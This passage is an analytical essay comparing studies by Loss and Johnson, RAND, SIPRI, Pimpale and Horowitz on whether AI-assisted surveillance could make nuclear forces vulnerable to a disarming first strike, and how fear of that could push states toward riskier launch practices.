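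A more recent estimate also suggests that some launchers could survive a first strike. CSIS used a model by Wu Riqiang to estimate the effect of an American strike on China's mobile missiles, and found that very few would survive in peacetime. In the 2030s, if American sensors kept improving and China put its force on high alert, as many as 22 launchers might remain, with just under 30 working 425-kiloton warheads. The United States might then need missile defences to stop them. Advocates of missile defence think future systems should aim to stop an attack of that size, so the result does not by itself guarantee that China could retaliate.

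### Kallenborn's brief window

Kallenborn pointed out that analysts could check the software's results, and also argued that AI allows cheap drones to be used in large numbers. A swarm could carry several kinds of sensor and check one reading against another, which would give the attacker something closer to the independent second look in the table above.

Kallenborn also argued that an attacker could wait for a brief window in which it knew where every launcher was, rather than having to find them all constantly. If it had a 1 per cent chance of locating the whole force on any given day, and each day were independent, its chance of doing so at least once in a year would be about 97 per cent. This seriously challenges any argument that relies on how poorly the search does on an average day.

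The attacker needs to know how many launchers there are to recognise a day when it has located them all. If it has located 50 and the enemy has built 52, it could wrongly conclude that it has found every one. A few decoys on the list could cause the same mistake. The estimates from Iran differed by more than a hundred launchers even after weeks of close surveillance, which suggests how difficult this count could be. Kallenborn himself thought AI unlikely to threaten nuclear forces day to day. He added that the attacker would need enough weapons within range and that the opportunity might not arise during a crisis. His argument applies most to a small force that stays in known bases in peacetime.

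### Submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and Loss and Johnson's points about images of vehicles hardly apply to them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that only low-frequency sound travels far in the ocean, and that the ocean distorts it. Submarines are getting quieter while shipping adds to the background noise, and nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they sometimes collide.

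AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources. Sonar could pick up a possible submarine, a magnetic sensor could register its steel hull, and a radar satellite might detect its slight surface wake. Underwater drones could then follow it. Winter-Levy doubts this would allow reliable tracking. Covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, and most have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. The other side could also jam or sabotage sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are unsure whether much more advanced AI could defeat nuclear arsenals, but they too point out that physics limits how much usable engine noise travels through the water for AI to analyze.

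Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, makes a more optimistic case for finding submarines. The paper proposes large fleets of radar satellites to look for wakes, and laser satellites that could detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. The wakes show up only in certain conditions, and the lasers need clear weather. Lasers also lose light with depth. If water absorbs or scatters 3 per cent of the light per metre (an illustrative figure), only about five millionths survives the trip down 200 metres and back. Pimpale accepts that satellites would give only temporary positions and that underwater drones would have to track submarines continuously.

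A submarine's safety also depends on which country owns it. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. China may now have a similar problem. According to CSIS, China's six missile submarines are far noisier than American and Russian ones, and in a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. The outlook is better for the quietest submarines. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will probably remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least another 20 years.

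### Would a large lead in AI be enough?

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, conclude that AI probably will not end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to neutralize every submarine, mobile launcher and silo at once, and one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. The defender can respond with low-tech measures, such as hanging netting over roads, building decoys or driving launchers faster. The attacker also could not rehearse the whole attack, and Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system's report of where all of China's weapons were.

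Pimpale thinks this underestimates what a country with a large lead in AI could build. By the mid-2030s, AI that does most of the intellectual work of engineering might cut that country's military hardware costs to a tenth, while a rival without such AI would still pay the old price. The leading country could then afford satellites to find launchers and submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop the missiles that survived a first strike.

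Pimpale gives the example of an interceptor that costs $10 million and a missile that costs $1 million. At those prices, the attacker has the advantage. The defender would have it if the interceptor cost only $100,000, but that would take a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two prices equal.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, the two companies Pimpale examines, research and overheads make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale argues that many parts are expensive mainly because of the engineering and testing behind them. For example, a device that satellites use to determine which way they are facing can cost over $100,000, though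 its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

Cheaper satellites would improve coverage the most. Pimpale assumes that the radar fleet built to find submarines would also find mobile launchers, an assumption open to the objection Loss made to Lieber and Press. More frequent satellite passes make it harder for a launcher to move unseen between them, but they don't reveal what is inside a tunnel, and netting and decoys may remain cheaper than the sensors needed to defeat them.

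The disagreement is partly about speed. Lalwani accepts that a sudden leap in AI could overturn the argument that a first strike would fail, because much of that argument assumes rivals have time to respond. Thousands of new satellites and interceptors would be hard to hide, so a rival would probably have some warning. Pimpale expects the rival to use that time to build more silos, submarines and launchers, but thinks each addition could cost the rival more than the leading country would spend to counter it.

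## How the argument compares with RAND and SIPRI studies

Loss and Johnson concede near the end of their article that a government might order a first strike even if it expected to miss some launchers. They think it could judge a slightly better search "good enough", especially if it overestimated how well its missile defences would stop whatever survived. In his longer paper, Loss gives the example of leaders who strike first to limit the damage because they believe an enemy nuclear attack is about to begin.

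The weaker side could add to the danger. A state with a small arsenal has little reason to believe a rival's promise never to use better software to hunt its missiles, so it may hedge by changing its forces or launch procedures in case the rival's counterforce improves. Loss and Johnson name two such changes, pre-delegation and co-location. Pre-delegation lets field commanders launch without waiting for an order from the leader. Co-location keeps warheads with the missile units instead of storing them separately. Both make it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation, but they also make it easier for someone to launch by mistake or without permission.

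### How better surveillance could worsen a Korean crisis

In 2019 North Korea had an estimated total of up to 60 nuclear warheads. Loss thinks it probably kept them underground in peacetime, perhaps disassembled to give the leader tight control, and would disperse its launchers in a crisis. Suppose its leaders then learn that American software has become better at recognising launchers but still misses some.

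North Korea would want to make its missiles harder to destroy, but Loss sees problems with every way of doing so. Silos would be vulnerable to accurate American weapons. The nine-axle vehicle that carries the Hwasong-15, an intercontinental missile, cannot cross much of the country's rough terrain. Camouflage and decoys are more promising, but preparing hiding places may attract attention, and crews need an open communications channel to receive a launch order. Changing who may launch and when would be cheaper and quicker.

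North Korea would also have a stronger reason to fire early. In Loss's account, it would use shorter-range nuclear missiles to stop an invasion and hold back its intercontinental missiles to deter American nuclear retaliation. That deterrent weakens if North Korea expects to lose the missiles it is holding back. To use invented numbers, suppose it has ten of them, with one warhead each, and American defences have an independent 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead.

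| North Korea's choice | Missiles fired | Chance that at least one warhead gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fire before an American strike | 10 | 65% |
| Wait, and lose six missiles to a strike | 4 | 34% |
| Wait, and lose eight because surveillance has improved | 2 | 19% |

The improved surveillance is far from good enough to disarm North Korea, but it almost halves the country's chance of retaliating successfully after waiting. Missile defences add to the pressure not to wait because, as Loss notes, a larger salvo has a better chance of getting a warhead through.

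To fire in time, North Korea would have to rely more on pre-delegation, co-location and a high state of alert. Suppose anyone with authority to launch has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of doing so because of panic or a false report. Over a 30-day crisis, the risk is about 0.3 per cent if only the leader has that authority. If 20 launcher crews have it and their mistakes are independent, the risk is about 6 per cent. Real launch systems have safeguards that this calculation leaves out, but giving more people the authority to launch creates more opportunities for error.

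Loss also describes a slower danger. If North Korea responds by building more missiles, the United States may expand its means of destroying them, which could make China fear for its own relatively small arsenal.

This argument is based on incentives, and Loss gives no example of a state that has loosened its launch procedures because of AI. A dictator who values tight control might also hesitate to give officers launch authority. But fear that the search is improving is enough for the mechanism to work, even without a breakthrough in AI.

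The article's reassurance is therefore limited. Loss concludes in his longer paper that a new and less stable era of counterforce has probably begun. He attributes this mainly to mistrust and the perception of threats, as he and Johnson do in the article. But the effects of mistrust are hard to separate from those of technology. The United States and North Korea mistrusted each other long before anyone used AI to look for missiles, and better surveillance would give North Korea a new reason to act on that mistrust.

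### RAND's workshops

RAND had been studying the same problem for two years. In May and June 2017 it held three workshops on how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040, which Geist and Lohn described in their 2018 report. In the first, 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers, imagined future conflicts and looked for ways nuclear powers might use AI. In one of these conflicts, Pakistan used tactical nuclear weapons to make an invading Indian force withdraw. The second workshop had 19 participants, among them prominent AI researchers and experts from the nuclear weapons laboratories. In the third, 15 people, including US Army, Pentagon and State Department officials, considered what policymakers could do.

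At the second workshop, participants split into groups to discuss whether AI could track and target a country's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, concluded that it could. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these systems, one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from real examples. This group thought most machine-learning methods were inherently vulnerable to deception, and that states could exploit this to hide their launchers.

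This split fits Loss and Johnson's complaint that strategists expect too much of AI because they do not understand it, but the evidence is slight because it comes from one discussion among a few people. The officials at the third workshop also suggested attacking the sensors and communications that supply the software with data, a defence that doesn't depend on fooling the software itself.

Geist and Lohn sort the opinions they heard into three schools. "Complacents" think the data are too poor and the problems too complex for even advanced AI to upset the nuclear balance. "Alarmists" think AI could make nuclear forces vulnerable, or at least make a country fear that its forces are vulnerable. Some of them would keep AI out of nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" focus on how an enemy could trick or corrupt AI. They think this weakness could reassure a state that knows how to hide its launchers,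 but could also embolden an attacker who expects to fool the other side's warning system.

On technology, Loss and Johnson are close to the Complacents and share their two main objections. Their points about disguise and poisoned data would also support the Subversionist view. On perception, they are closer to the Alarmists, because they accept that even an imperfect system could frighten a weak state into dangerous precautions. But they treat this risk as a qualification to their argument, whereas Geist and Lohn make it central.

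Geist and Lohn write that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". They add that a system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. One possible reason is that it could tempt its owner to gamble while leaving the other side with enough weapons to think that firing first would help. Workshop participants expected the greatest risk just after AI made something new possible, before anyone understood its limits.

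This finding weakens the reassurance that Loss and Johnson draw from AI's technical limits. If they are right that officials overestimate AI, an attacker may trust it to find all of a rival's nuclear weapons when it can't, and the rival may fear that it can. Their technical argument gives good reason to expect some weapons to survive a disarming strike, but it can prevent the strike only if decision-makers accept it. Loss acknowledges this problem, warning that too much faith in AI could lead to bad decisions about using force.

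Geist and Lohn think such fears had already affected Russia. It had planned to rely on mobile missiles but was investing again in a large silo-based missile, the Sarmat, and they infer that it had lost confidence in the mobile ones. Russia may have had other motives, and Loss notes that it explains its new weapons as a response to American missile defences. Because an attack might destroy the silos, Russia might have to launch while enemy warheads were still on their way, which would leave its leaders little time to recognise a false alarm.

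### SIPRI's survey of nuclear-armed states

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ran a two-year project that covered much more than the search for missiles. In May 2019, four months before the article appeared, it published a volume of essays by 14 experts from Europe and North America, which Loss cites. Avin and Amadae's *Autonomy and Machine Learning as Risk Factors* (2019), for example, examined the computer systems that support nuclear command and surveillance. Jean-Marc Rickli considered whether AI could end the assumption that missile submarines are safe from a first strike.

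SIPRI also held regional workshops in Sweden, China and Sri Lanka, and one in New York for participants from several regions. Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues drew on these workshops and on a survey of public sources about eight nuclear-armed states for *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020). They left out Israel because it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. The report came out in June 2020, nine months after Loss and Johnson's article.

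All eight states had made AI a priority, but little official information was available about its place in their nuclear forces. In North Korea, Boulanin and colleagues found university research on robots that avoid obstacles and software that detects network intruders, but no public evidence of machine learning in the nuclear programme. This lack of evidence does not make Loss's scenario less plausible, because pre-delegation and co-location do not require AI.

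Boulanin and colleagues thought it too early to determine AI's net effect on strategic stability, partly because the effect depends on who uses it. A weaker power may lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if a dominant rival improves its forces with AI, but the relationship may become more stable if the weaker power uses AI to protect its weapons. AI might also provide faster and more reliable warning of an attack, or help inspectors check compliance with arms-control treaties. Loss and Johnson briefly mention both possibilities.

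Boulanin and colleagues also doubted that AI would make the oceans transparent. They were more concerned about autonomous vehicles monitoring narrow waters, which could especially worry China, France, India and Britain because each has only a few missile submarines.

Boulanin and colleagues also found it hard to imagine AI alone causing a nuclear war. They thought political tension and poor communication would matter at least as much, which is close to Loss and Johnson's view. But Boulanin and colleagues stressed that states might react to AI long before it worked. Outsiders can count missiles more easily than they can judge software, so a state may overestimate its rival's AI. It might then build more weapons, put them on higher alert or automate their launch.

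Boulanin and colleagues expected the latest advances in AI to take many years, perhaps decades, to become military capabilities. That estimate now looks too long for conventional war, since American forces were using AI to help choose targets in Iran less than six years later. It may still hold for nuclear forces, where governments have more reason to be cautious and publish much less.

### Comparing the three

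| | Loss and Johnson (2019) | Geist and Lohn (2018) | Boulanin and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Will AI make a disarming strike possible? | How might AI affect the risk of nuclear war? | How might AI affect stability in different regions? |
| Scope of AI | Mainly image recognition | Tracking, targeting and advice to leaders | Machine learning and autonomy throughout nuclear and related forces |
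| Method | Technical and strategic argument | Three workshops and a launcher model | Four workshops and a survey of eight states |
| Time horizon | "Foreseeable future" | 2040 | No fixed date |
| Second-strike forces | Remain a deterrent | Experts disagree | Effect varies by country; submarines remain hard to find |
| Main danger | Hedging and a "good enough" strike | Belief in a system that may not work | Insecurity that leads to riskier nuclear policies |
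| Remedy | Better technical understanding | Limits on weapons near launchers; cooperation as AI develops | Awareness, openness, joint work and agreed limits |

Loss and Johnson ask the narrowest question and give the firmest answer. The other two reports do not contradict it, since neither predicts that AI will make a disarming strike reliable. But they suggest that AI could increase the risk of nuclear war even if such a strike remains unreliable. The proposed remedies reflect this difference. A better-informed debate might correct exaggerated hopes for AI, but it would not reassure a state that fears its rival's intentions. Geist and Lohn suggest a verifiable agreement to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike a certain distance from mobile launchers. Their model showed that an attacker would need such weapons nearby, and inspectors can check the location of weapons more easily than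 the capabilities of software.

Workshops are a good way to learn what informed people believe and why they disagree, but they cannot establish whether software can find launchers, because that requires tests and secret data. Their results also depend on who takes part. Geist and Lohn thought that Complacents might be underrepresented at RAND's workshops because the AI engineers who came were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues. Workshops are more useful for understanding fear, since a state's reaction depends on what its officials believe. SIPRI's meetings outside the West help here. Boulanin and colleagues report, for instance, that Chinese experts took a marked interest in threats to missile submarines. Such experts can describe the concerns in their country, but they can't predict with certainty what its leaders would do in a crisis.

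### Newer work on AI and escalation

More recent studies have paid greater attention to AI outside nuclear forces. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, June 2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer point out that conventional and nuclear forces often share equipment. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. An AI-assisted attack in a conventional war could therefore damage nuclear forces, or seem to threaten them, even if the attacker did not intend it.

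Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied nuclear arsenals to remain fairly secure in the near term, but think small ones may become more vulnerable. They give India, North Korea and Pakistan as examples of states with smaller and less varied forces. Loss and Johnson's broad statement about "today's nuclear forces" obscures this difference, which matters because Loss and Johnson expected states with small arsenals to be the most likely to hedge. Chernavskikh and Palayer also think that concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

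Their paper also helps explain why co-locating warheads and launchers is risky. China and India typically store them apart in peacetime, which slows a launch and gives officials more time to discover a mistake. A state that mated its warheads to its missiles because it feared AI-assisted surveillance would lose some of that time. If its commanders also relied on AI for advice, they might have less time to question a faulty recommendation.

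Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that how a state uses AI depends mainly on its confidence in its second-strike forces. A state that is sure it can retaliate has little reason to accept an unreliable system for the sake of speed, while one that fears a disarming strike may be more willing to automate its warning or launch systems. AI-assisted surveillance could therefore encourage the country being watched to use AI in dangerous ways. Horowitz thinks North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be especially tempted to do so.

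Horowitz also suggests that autocrats might use AI to depend less on soldiers they do not trust. This is a different answer to the control problem in Loss's Korean scenario, because a leader who would not give his officers launch authority might give some of it to a machine. That would reduce the danger of a rogue commander but add that of a software error.

Horowitz says it is "unclear" whether AI surveillance will undermine second-strike forces, because an attacker would also face obstacles unrelated to AI. But he says the threat would be more serious if AI and related technologies, such as batteries and communications, progressed faster than most experts expect.

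Like Geist and Lohn, Horowitz thinks the danger changes as people gain experience. In his model, users first trust a new technology too much, then too little, and eventually learn what it can do. The period of overconfidence is the most dangerous, because a government that overestimated its AI surveillance might take risks in a crisis. Greater reliability does not necessarily remove this danger. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. They did worse than people without one, because they missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its advice even when fully reliable information contradicted it. Analysts checking a list of possible launchers could make the same mistakes.

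Horowitz offers this as a theory and says there is too little evidence about AI in nuclear forces to test it. His proposed remedies include training users in the limits of AI and an international agreement to keep people in control of nuclear launches. He recognises that states with vulnerable arsenals might refuse to sign because they have the most to gain from launching automatically.
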